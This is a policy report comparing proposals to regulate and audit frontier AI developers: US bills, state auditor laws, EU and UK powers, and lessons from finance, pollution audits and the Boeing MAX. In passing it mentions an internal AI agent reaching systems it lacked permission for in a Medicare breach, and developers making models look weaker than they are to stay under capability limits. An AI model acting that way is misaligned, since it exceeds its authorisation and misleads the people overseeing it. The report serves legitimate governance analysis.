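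Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce licensing, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Usually, an official who wants to stop a product must first learn that it exists and then show that it is dangerous. Under licensing, the developer has to make its case first, and any delay keeps the model off the market. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute would still matter, because an administration can abandon an informal practice at any time.

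Under the MONITOR Act, the government would rely on private bodies called independent verification organisations to do the testing, as some US states have also chosen to. The Commerce Department regulator would need staff who knew enough to judge a private tester's plan, as the FAA needs staff who can judge a manufacturer's tests.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its House sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, making it the only one of the three with support from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so the intentions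 of people at the company would matter much less in a case like the Medicare breach.

Evaluators stationed at the company could see things a visitor would miss, including how its staff use a model months before customers do. US bank supervisors already place examiners at the largest banks for similar reasons. But the evaluators would spend every day among the people they oversee, and some would probably hope for a job there, so the arrangement would need rules on rotation and later employment.

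The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), currently a testing body, a power that no aviation authority has. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on development inputs such as computing power. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs would be easier to check, because an inspector can count chips and hours. Limits on capability growth would depend on evaluations, and a developer near its limit would have a reason to make its model look weaker than it is.

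The main weakness of the SAFE draft is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in the middle of 2027, the delayed measures would begin around the end of 2028, several generations of models from now. They may well begin later, because the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bills it has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors will have to start again in the new one.

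Some of that delay is hard to avoid, because a regulator must recruit staff and write standards before it can fairly punish anyone for breaking them. Early emergency powers are a sensible way to cover the gap, but they would work poorly on their own. To halt a model in time, the secretary would need to know what it could do, and the evaluators who could determine that would not be in place until the rest of the act took effect.

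### Sunstein's commission

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, would create the agency first and let it decide more of the policy. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) offers 16 notes on its design, which he calls preliminary and tentative. He leans towards a five-member commission with a chair, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because five people deliberate more and bring more perspectives than a single administrator. He would like it to be independent of the president but doubts that Congress still has the constitutional authority to make it so.

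Sunstein is confident that the commission should be able to investigate, require regular reports from AI companies, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review the rules and penalties, and probably the emergency orders. He is unsure whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should fund it. The licensing question matters because, without that power, the commission would normally have to act after a release, or make a general rule in advance and wait for someone to break it.

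Making rules in advance also takes time. A US agency must usually publish a proposal, consider public comments, give its reasons and defend the result in court, and Sunstein suggests that the commission might generally have to weigh costs against benefits too. Weighing them can stop a regulator from imposing expensive rules that achieve little, but it requires estimates of likelihood that frontier AI lacks. A rule about a particular safeguard could also be out of date before the procedure ends. Emergency orders would help in a crisis, but not with routine updates to technical rules. The commission could write rules that require results, such as keeping an agent off systems it has no permission to enter, and put the technical detail in guidance that it can revise faster.

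### How the plans compare

| Plan | What brings in the officials? | Who tests the model? | Main power | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's regulator | Operating in Australia; incidents must be reported | Australia's AISI | Financial penalties, perhaps with new criminal offences | Legislation planned for 2027 |
| British MPs' proposals | Training, internal use, release and incidents | The UK AISI, at present by consent | Restricting or halting deployment | Recommendations to the government |
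| MONITOR Act | A planned release | Private verification organisations | Refusing approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside the company | Blocking release; limits on growth in capabilities | Discussion draft |
| Sunstein's commission | Regular reports, investigations and emergencies | Left open | Rules, civil penalties and emergency orders | Outline by one scholar |

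The Medicare breach shows how much it matters what triggers oversight. The agent was internal, so a regulator that examined models only before release would have had no reason to look at it. Evaluators working under the SAFE draft might have tested it first if the final law treated an agent in a training or evaluation run as "deployed". That is far from certain, since developers carry out billions of such runs and nobody could approve each one. Australia's proposed duty to maintain security controls throughout development fits the case better because it would apply whether or not a model counted as deployed, although Australian officials would have trouble checking compliance in an American data centre.

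The plans are vaguest about staff and money. After Albanese's announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for people to test models and investigate incidents. The British MPs warn that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can bring together people with the right skills. Of the two American bills, the SAFE draft would probably need far more public employees. Ten evaluators at each of five companies would total 50, more than the EU AI Office's entire evaluation unit had when its powers began. The MONITOR Act would move much of that work to private organisations.

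The new plans only partly adopt aviation's separation of investigators from regulators. Sunstein would give both jobs to one commission. Australia's institute would be separate from the regulator, but both would be part of a government that may have to explain its own failures, which in September 2026 included an unread email and nine days of delay.

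## How states hire or license private auditors

A government that cannot recruit enough people to test models and investigate incidents can get private firms to do the work. Britain's financial regulators have done so for more than 20 years, and the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power over frontier developers. In both cases officials decide what the outsiders investigate. In American states, by contrast, developers mostly hire their own auditors, and the state either regulates the auditors or requires the audits.

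### A British "skilled person" review

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, to get a report on a firm from an outside expert. The expert, which the FCA calls a skilled person, is usually a company, such as an accountancy or consulting firm.

The FCA can start a review if it is concerned about a firm's activities or wants more analysis, without having to show that the firm has broken a rule. The FCA says that it sets the scope of every review and that the firm always pays.

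The FCA chooses skilled persons from a panel of companies, described in its *Skilled person reviews* and divided into "lots" by subject, such as governance or financial crime. Sometimes the FCA appoints the skilled person, signs the contract and recovers the cost from the firm. At other times the firm appoints and signs, but the FCA must approve its choice. FCA rules require the firm's contract to let the skilled person report directly to the FCA, so the firm cannot use a confidentiality clause to hide unwelcome findings.

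The firm must give the skilled person whatever help they reasonably need, and a court can enforce that duty. The firm normally sees a draft and can point out errors of fact before the finished report goes to the FCA. The FCA then decides whether to make the firm change its procedures, open a formal investigation or take no further action. The public seldom sees these reports. In 2018 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published one about the Royal Bank of Scotland's treatment of struggling small businesses, after the FCA had declined to publish it in full.

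The FCA uses the power sparingly. It commissioned 11 reviews from October to December 2025, according to its *Number of Skilled Persons Reports commissioned in 2025/26 Q3*, and only four in the next three months, according to its *Number of Skilled Persons Reports commissioned in 2025/26 Q4*. Six of the 15 reviews were about controls and risk management, and three about governance. Most of this work is therefore auditing, as this report uses the word, and has little in common with testing a model.

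The FCA's *Reference Case Number* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, gives the costs of three reviews of insurance businesses that finished in 2025/26. The FCA contracted one itself for £257,940, and the firms contracted the other two for about £367,000 in total. An investigation of a frontier model would probably cost more, since METR's unpaid inquiry used about $400,000 worth of computing. Even several times that sum would be small for a developer with revenues in the billions.

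A power like this would have considerably changed the inquiry into the Hugging Face hack, even with the same investigators. A regulator could have appointed METR and Redwood Research, chosen the dates they examined, received the full report and billed OpenAI.

But copying section 166 would not be enough to achieve this. A financial firm needs the FCA's permission to do business, so it has a strong reason to cooperate, whereas no frontier developer needs similar permission to train or sell a model in Britain. The FCA also has thousands of staff who know the industry well enough to ask the right questions. An AI regulator with few experts could hire a good auditor and still give it the wrong instructions.

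### The EU's power to appoint experts

The closest equivalent to section 166 for AI is Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It lets the Commission, acting through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's information isn't enough to show whether the developer has complied with the act. The Commission can also order an evaluation to investigate a risk that might affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel of independent experts.

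The Commission can do the evaluation with its own staff or appoint outside experts, including members of the panel. The experts must be independent of all AI developers, and they work for the Commission and report to it. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission must pay for the evaluation itself because it cannot charge the developer under the act.

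The experts can run the model themselves and need not rely on the company's paperwork, which goes further than most skilled person reviews. This could matter a good deal to the AI Office because its evaluation unit is so small. In August 2026 the office sent developers requests for information, a step that would normally come before an evaluation of compliance.

The AI Office also buys technical help in advance. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total, divided into six lots. Five covered specific risks, including cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons. The contractors' work would include modelling those risks and building tests for them. The sixth lot was for software to evaluate AI agents. These contracts improve the office's ability to examine any model, whereas an appointment under Article 92 would send someone to investigate a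 particular developer.

### The case for a regulatory market

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious role for private firms in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, a government decides what results it wants, such as a limit on how often a certain kind of accident may happen. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods would achieve those results. Every AI company must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The regulators compete for customers, write the detailed requirements and check that their customers meet them. The government checks the results and can take away the licence of any regulator that falls short.

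This arrangement is attractive because each side does what it is good at. Elected governments have the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, but they are slow to write technical rules and find it hard to pay what AI researchers earn elsewhere. A private regulator could hire those researchers and change a test within weeks of learning that a new model had made it useless. Competition would also give it a reason to look for cheaper and more accurate methods, which a public body with no rivals might not have.

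But competition could also reward the regulator that asks the least of its customers. The scheme relies on the government to notice this and withdraw the licence, which requires measuring results. That is feasible where accidents are common, as with cars, but much harder for the disasters that frontier developers worry about, which may never have happened before. A lax private regulator and a strict one could both go years without a catastrophe, and the government would have no easy way to tell them apart.

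A private regulator would also have very few customers. Perhaps half a dozen companies train the most capable models, so a regulator could lose a large part of its income if one of them left. In most markets, many informed buyers keep sellers in check, but here the buyers are the companies that the seller is supposed to regulate.

None of the American laws creates the full regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark propose, in which companies must buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. Illinois requires companies to buy the service but does not require the provider to have a licence. California and Connecticut have adopted licensing but let companies choose whether to buy.

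### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois followed California and New York in requiring large AI developers to publish safety information and report incidents, but Levi and colleagues note that it went significantly further by requiring a yearly outside audit. From 1 January 2028, a company must have a safety framework and hire an auditor if it has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A company that crosses those thresholds later has 90 days before it must hire an auditor.

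Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. No state agency has to approve the choice or keep a list of suitable firms, so an Illinois auditor is not a licensed auditor as this report uses the term.

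The auditor examines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act that requires it to publish and follow a safety framework and to release information about each new model. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. A different section requires the developer to report incidents to the state within 72 hours, so the auditor doesn't have to check that duty directly. It may still come up in the audit, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

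The developer writes the framework, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can fail to meet. Suppose an auditor had examined OpenAI after the Medicare breach. If the framework had promised certain safeguards for internal agents, the auditor could have reported that this agent lacked them. If the framework had been vague about safeguards, the auditor might have found nothing wrong. Because the audit is annual, the finding could also have come many months after the breach.

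The auditor gives the full report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer can redact that copy too. Permitted reasons include trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and the developer must explain what kind of material it removed and why. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, says the developer must provide the audit report to the state but doesn't mention that the developer can redact it.

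The limit matters because the removed passages may be the ones that would help an official decide whether to act. Illinois exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from its freedom of information law, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one occasionally, perhaps in a legal investigation. But in an ordinary year the state sees only what the developer chooses to share. Developers also have a reason to be cautious, as Cooley warns its readers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege.

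### California regulates the auditors

Governor Newsom signed California's two laws on this subject on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, expressly does not require any company to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) or undergo an audit, according to the enacted text as CalMatters reproduces it. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide what an organisation has to show to become an IVO, and how the state can suspend or remove one. Applicants must set out their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use.

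The developer would choose the IVO and could pay it at market rates, but the payment could not depend on the result. An IVO's yearly report to the state must cover its methods and any change in its governance or funding that affects its independence. The report need not include what the IVO found at any particular developer, so an official could read it without learning whether the models the IVO examined are safe.

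The bill changed so much in the legislature that descriptions of earlier drafts are a poor guide to the law. It began as a bill about how long occupational therapists keep their records. Senator Jerry McNerney then rewrote it so that the attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence against lawsuits for personal injury or property damage. A later draft weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The final law contains neither the defence nor the presumption, and provides only that an audit under a recognised standard is relevant to such a lawsuit but does not settle it.

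As late as July 2026, the bill would also have created a seven-member state commission on AI safety. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, the commission would have written standards for complying with state law and standards for identifying systems that went well beyond it. The enacted law has no commission. The Government Operations Agency must study existing standards and set criteria for IVOs, but it no longer has to write a safety standard for models. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

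This was probably the most important change. A commission with its own standards would have given California some public expertise and auditors a common benchmark. Without it, two IVOs could test the same model differently and reach different conclusions, and the state would have no standard for deciding which was right. But nobody yet knows how to write a good standard for frontier models, and a bad one could be hard to remove.

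The companion law covers everyone who audits compliance with state law, not only IVOs. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), joining the state's register depends mainly on disclosure. The auditor pays a fee and supplies its certifications, a short description of its services and an account of its procedures. The agency does not have to test the auditor's competence first, and must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

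The auditor gives its report to the company it examined, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to send it to the state or publish it. But the auditor must list in the report anything within the scope of the audit that it did not assess, and any important gaps in its access. A customer or court that received the report from the developer could then see how much the auditor had been unable to check.

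AB 1405 also limits conflicts of interest. An auditor may not examine its own work. Individuals may not work on an audit of a company that employed them on the same subject in the previous 12 months. They also may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier draft that would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year afterwards. The final law dropped that rule, so an auditor may join the developer soon after finishing a report.

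Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate an auditor and remove it from the register. Licensed accountants satisfy many of the requirements by following their own profession's rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This would make it easy for large accounting firms to enter the market, though experience of financial controls does not equip anyone to judge whether a model could escape from a test.

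The supply of auditors is also a more general problem. According to the same committee's analysis, several firms already audit AI, but the field grew largely because New York City began requiring audits of automated hiring tools. The analysis also cites a warning from the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, that AI auditing lacks comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources. The state agency expected an earlier version of the register to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

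California may be building the register now so that it can require audits later. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive she saw the laws as a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI also welcomed them, although it would prefer a federal requirement. If California does require audits, its rules on auditors will matter far more than they do now. In the meantime, those rules may affect some audits that developers commission for Illinois, because the two states require very similar safety frameworks and a developer might use one audit for both.

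### Connecticut offers a reward

Connecticut will approve up to five IVOs in a pilot programme that runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. Developers can choose whether to have their models verified. The state's Department of Consumer Protection chooses which IVOs take part, and each developer presumably chooses among them. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) does not specify who pays, but the IVO will probably charge the developer, since verification is voluntary.

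Developers have a legal incentive to get their models verified. If a verified model injures someone or damages property and the victim sues, the developer can use the verification as evidence, as long as the IVO's approved programme covers that type of harm. The developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. It also cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. This limit is sensible because a private firm's approval could otherwise weaken the state's own case.

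Under Connecticut's act, each IVO applicant chooses which harms its programme will cover, then proposes a definition of acceptable risk, the measures to use and the target levels. The department can reject a weak application, but it does not have to set any goals of its own. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813 and campaigned for this model, describes a smaller role for the private bodies, in which Connecticut sets safety goals and IVOs work out how to meet them. Hadfield describes the programme in similar terms.

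A small consumer protection department, working "within available appropriations", could therefore approve a private firm's view of how much risk the public should bear. The British MPs wanted an elected government to make that choice. Five IVOs might also each define acceptable risk differently, and a developer could choose the one whose definition its model already met.

An earlier version of the pilot gave the state more control. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) required the department to sign a memorandum of understanding with each IVO. The memorandum would define the harms covered and set minimum standards for verification. Later in the same session, the legislature repealed that version and replaced it with one in which the IVOs set the minimum standards. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) calls the new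 provisions "substantially similar". That is true in most respects, but the memorandum was the closest that any of these state laws came to a contract between the government and the auditor.

The IVOs must share data with the department and report to it each year, and developers must take part in a way that is transparent to the public. The act does not say what this transparency involves or require anyone to publish a full assessment. The department can remove an IVO if its process is misleading or ineffective, or if a model it verified causes a harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and this exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods.

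In Connecticut, the department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, using criteria from a research institute at the University of Connecticut. That is only 15 months after the programme starts, and some of that time will go on approving IVOs and signing up developers. If few developers volunteer, the evaluators will learn more about whether the reward is large enough to attract them than about the quality of the audits. Virginia has been more cautious. In April its governor signed a law that only directs a state commission to study IVOs.

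These dates weaken the claim that private auditing is fast. Illinois will not require audits before 2028, California's criteria may not be ready until then, and Connecticut's pilot starts in October 2027. Australia could have a regulator at about the same time if parliament passes the planned legislation in 2027. Even so, an IVO may well update its tests faster than a regulator could.

### Federal plans

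The White House's Super Intelligence Force has set a much earlier deadline, giving developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. No state will have approved an IVO by then, so developers will have to choose from existing firms and nonprofits without an official list. Because the developers hire the auditors, this is not state contracting, though it could come closer if federal officials wrote the auditors' instructions and received their full reports.

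U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give auditors no binding federal standards to measure developers against. They would have to rely on state law or on the developers' own promises, as auditors in Illinois will.

Anthropic has proposed stronger rules for the auditors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June that an independent third party should have to test powerful models for cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the government should be able to block a model that fails. The Assembly privacy committee quotes the company's accompanying framework, which would let the evaluator read unredacted risk reports and publish a review, including of whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could publish its concerns, including about how the developer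 behaved during the review.

This would fix one of the main weaknesses of the Illinois law, under which the developer publishes the report after removing what it thinks it is allowed to remove. But developers would still choose their own evaluators. The proposal also comes from a company that the rules would cover, which is no reason to reject it, but a legislature should expect a developer to be more comfortable with an auditor it chooses than with one the government sends.

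### Which schemes are state-contracted?

| Scheme | Can the developer or firm refuse? | Who selects the auditor? | Who pays? | Subject of the examination | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 166 | No | The FCA, or the firm with the FCA's approval | The firm | Whatever the FCA specifies | The FCA, and usually the firm |
| EU, Article 92 | No | The Commission | The Commission | A model's compliance or its wider risks | The Commission |
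| Illinois, SB 315 | No, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Compliance with the framework and disclosure rules; internal controls | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes | The developer | Usually the developer | Controls needed to comply with state law; for IVOs, also the model's risks | The developer |
| Connecticut pilot | Yes | The developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Not specified, probably the developer | Harms that the IVO has chosen and the state has approved | The developer; the state gets data and yearly reports |

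Only Article 92 evaluations and the reviews in which the FCA makes the appointment are fully state-contracted, because officials both select the investigator and write the instructions. When a financial firm appoints its own skilled person, the arrangement is a hybrid, since the FCA can veto the firm's choice, decides the questions and receives the findings. An Illinois developer is free to choose its auditor and can withhold parts of the report from the state.

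Both groups include reviews paid for by the company under review. A British bank pays for its skilled person, and an Illinois developer will pay for its auditor. Illinois could therefore get most of the way to a section 166 review without spending much more public money, by giving its attorney general the power to approve the auditor, add questions and read the full report. Finding someone in the attorney general's office who knew which questions to add would be harder.

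## Independence: who chooses, pays and can dismiss the investigator

An auditor in Illinois will depend on the developer for next year's contract, and the head of a public regulator depends on politicians for their job and often their budget. Both may be honest, but each can lose something by reporting bad news, and one can estimate roughly when that loss is large enough to tempt them not to.

### What an honest report costs

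Suppose an auditor finds a serious failure at a developer and could leave it out of the report. Considering only money, reporting it pays if

p × L > q × F

Here p is the chance that someone later discovers that the auditor hid the failure, and L is what the auditor would then lose in fines, lawsuits and other clients. F is the value of the future work the auditor hopes to get from whoever hires it, and q is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing that work. The left side is the expected cost of hiding the failure, and the right side is the expected cost of reporting it.

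In an example with invented numbers, an auditor charges a developer $2 million a year and hopes to keep the client for five more years, so F is $10 million. If an honest report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, it costs the auditor $5 million on average. If the chance of getting caught is 10% and the penalty is $20 million, hiding the failure costs only $2 million on average, so the auditor does better by keeping quiet. To change that, the state would have to raise the chance of detection above 25% or the penalty above $50 million.

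If the state hires the same auditor for the same fee, officials who want the truth have no reason to drop the auditor for finding a failure. The developer may still complain successfully, so let q be 5%. An honest report then costs the auditor $0.5 million and hiding the failure still costs $2 million, so the auditor reports the failure.

The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result stops a developer from paying extra for a pass. But the developer can still hire someone else next year, so q may stay high. F is also likely to be high, because there are so few frontier developers that each client provides a large part of an auditor's income. And p may be low, since some of the most dangerous failures may never cause an accident that reveals them.

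### Paying auditors to look hard

The inequality leaves out conscience and professional pride, which keep many auditors honest. It also leaves out effort, and an auditor that never looks hard has no findings to hide. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) studies this problem with a mathematical model of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. In the model, an auditor can pay for good tools and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or save the money and catch nobody. The government can't tell which auditors are which, but the companies can, and some of them behave safely only when their auditor is good. Over time, auditors and companies copy whichever strategies earn the most.

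In the model, paying auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch fails. Companies behave well in front of good auditors, who therefore catch nobody and earn no bounties. The auditors then stop paying for good tools, and the companies go back to being unsafe. It works much better to pay every auditor and take the money back from any that misses unsafe behaviour, which Bova et al. call a "vigilant" incentive. If poor auditors catch nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of doing the job well. Even then, some auditors slacken and some companies take advantage.

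Bova et al. also modelled a government regulator, equally good at detection, in place of the auditors. It deterred more unsafe behaviour, but it also slowed companies down where the risks were small enough that society would have preferred faster progress. This result depends heavily on the assumption that auditors give up where the work doesn't pay while the regulator always works at full strength, although a real regulator can set priorities.

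There are other reasons not to rely too much on the model. It assumes that auditors never conceal what they find, so it covers laziness but not dishonesty. Vigilant incentives also helped less when ten companies dominated the AI market, and fewer than ten dominate frontier AI. The most useful lesson is probably that a government has to discover some unsafe behaviour itself to know when to take the money back.

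### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, many heavily polluting plants there needed a yearly audit from a certified private firm, which visited three times and measured pollutants in the air and water. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. The average price was about 24,000 rupees (around $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

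Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, instead of letting the plant choose, and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

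The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, with most reported readings just below it. Back-checks at a sample of these plants found that 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings.

Under the new rules, false passes fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at the plants that hired them. So the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest firms.

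About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it seems to have come from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This pattern fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raised its average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

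The experiment tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks as one package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The bonus for accuracy began later, and auditors then reported sharply higher pollution levels, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Gujarat's regulator introduced random assignment across the state in 2015.

A government could copy much of this for AI. It could charge every frontier developer a fee, pool the money and assign the auditors itself. Back-checks would be the hardest part to copy, because two competent teams testing the same model may disagree about how dangerous it is, while two laboratories sampling the same chimney in the same way should get similar results. Facts would be easier to back-check, such as whether the developer ran the tests it had promised or whether its logs match the auditor's account of those tests.

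### When US regulators made banks hire consultants

In a very large review of foreclosures, American bank regulators largely let the companies under investigation choose the investigators. In 2010, mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and carry out foreclosures, were accused of improperly signing foreclosure documents. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) responded in 2011 and 2012 by ordering 16 servicers, many of them banks, to hire consultants. The consultants were to examine foreclosures from 2009 and 2010 and identify borrowers who had lost money through the servicers' mistakes. Stipano (2013), an OCC lawyer, told the Senate that the agency required consultants because they supplied expertise and resources for correcting banks' failings.

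The servicers proposed the consultants, and the regulators checked the consultants' independence and approved their terms, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2013) by GAO, Congress's audit office. The OCC dismissed one consultant in 2012 over concerns about its independence. But such checks could do little about the general relationship between the two industries. *Independent Consultants* (Ashton, 2013), a Federal Reserve lawyer's testimony, pointed out that banks routinely hire consultants for other purposes. Many lawmakers objected that regulators had let banks pick firms that had already worked for those banks, according to a press report quoted in Better Markets' *GAO* (2014).

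The work soon became unmanageable. Some loan files ran to more than 2,000 pages, and a full review could take 50 hours. One consultant had about 2,600 test questions and another had 16,000. The regulators kept revising their guidance after the work began, which caused further delays.

By August 2012 the consultants had cost $1.7 billion, according to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014). By December, consultants for the servicers that settled in January 2013 had finished reviewing only about 14% of their assigned files. Across all servicers, consultants had found financial harm in 6.5% of completed files, but rates for individual servicers ranged from zero to almost 24%.

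The OCC expected the rest of the work to take at least one or two more years, and the consultants projected $2 billion or more in remaining fees. The OCC estimated that borrowers would get about $1.2 billion in compensation, less than the consultants had already cost. The regulators therefore ended the reviews at 15 of the 16 servicers during 2013. In exchange, the servicers agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash and provide $6 billion in other help, such as easier loan terms. For nearly all of the 4.4 million borrowers covered, the payment depended on broad categories and not on whether anyone had found an error in their file.

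The regulators would have struggled to notice a lenient consultant, though these figures don't prove that the consultants protected the banks. A low error rate could mean a careful servicer or a lenient consultant, and GAO found that the regulators' guidance was too broad and their monitoring too limited to ensure consistent reviews. The regulators also had little financial reason to keep the work small, because the servicers were paying for it.

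Britain's FCA, which also lets some firms appoint their own investigators, orders so few reviews that its staff have a better chance of following each one. An inquiry into a single AI incident would be much closer in scale to one of these than to the American reviews of millions of foreclosures. But an order to audit every internal use of every frontier model could become too large for a regulator to follow, as the American reviews did.

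### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

A public regulator doesn't depend on the company it oversees for its next contract, but it can still gradually come to serve that company's interests, which is known as capture. This can happen without bribery, because officials get most of their information from the company, work closely with its engineers and may hope to work there later. Politicians may also judge them by how quickly they approve the company's products. The official inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX describe how some of this happened at the FAA.

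The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018, false readings from a single sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots lost control. Much the same happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

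The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing's own unit, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. During the same period, Boeing extended MCAS, which it had designed for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, to low speeds and let it move the aircraft's stabiliser about four times as far. According to the inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need did not. A panel of international aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

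The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who served as FAA delegates knew about the test, and none of them told the FAA. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the Boeing delegates who replied said they had perceived potential "undue pressure". The delegates faced a choice similar to the auditor's, but they risked their careers rather than a contract.

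The FAA can less easily plead ignorance for what it did after the first crash, because by then it knew what MCAS could do. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a repair, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, and the EU and Britain did so the next day. The FAA waited until 13 March, when it said new evidence had linked the two accidents. It then kept the aircraft on the ground for 20 months.

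Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve individual delegates. Manufacturers must now also tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on a new critical feature. But Congress kept delegation, and an expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing managers could still retaliate against delegates, for example through their pay.

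An AI regulator could easily repeat the mistake over MCAS, because developers keep changing their models and officials would usually hear about a change from the developer. A duty to report such changes would help only if the regulator had enough staff to read the reports and ask what was missing.

### Pressure from politicians

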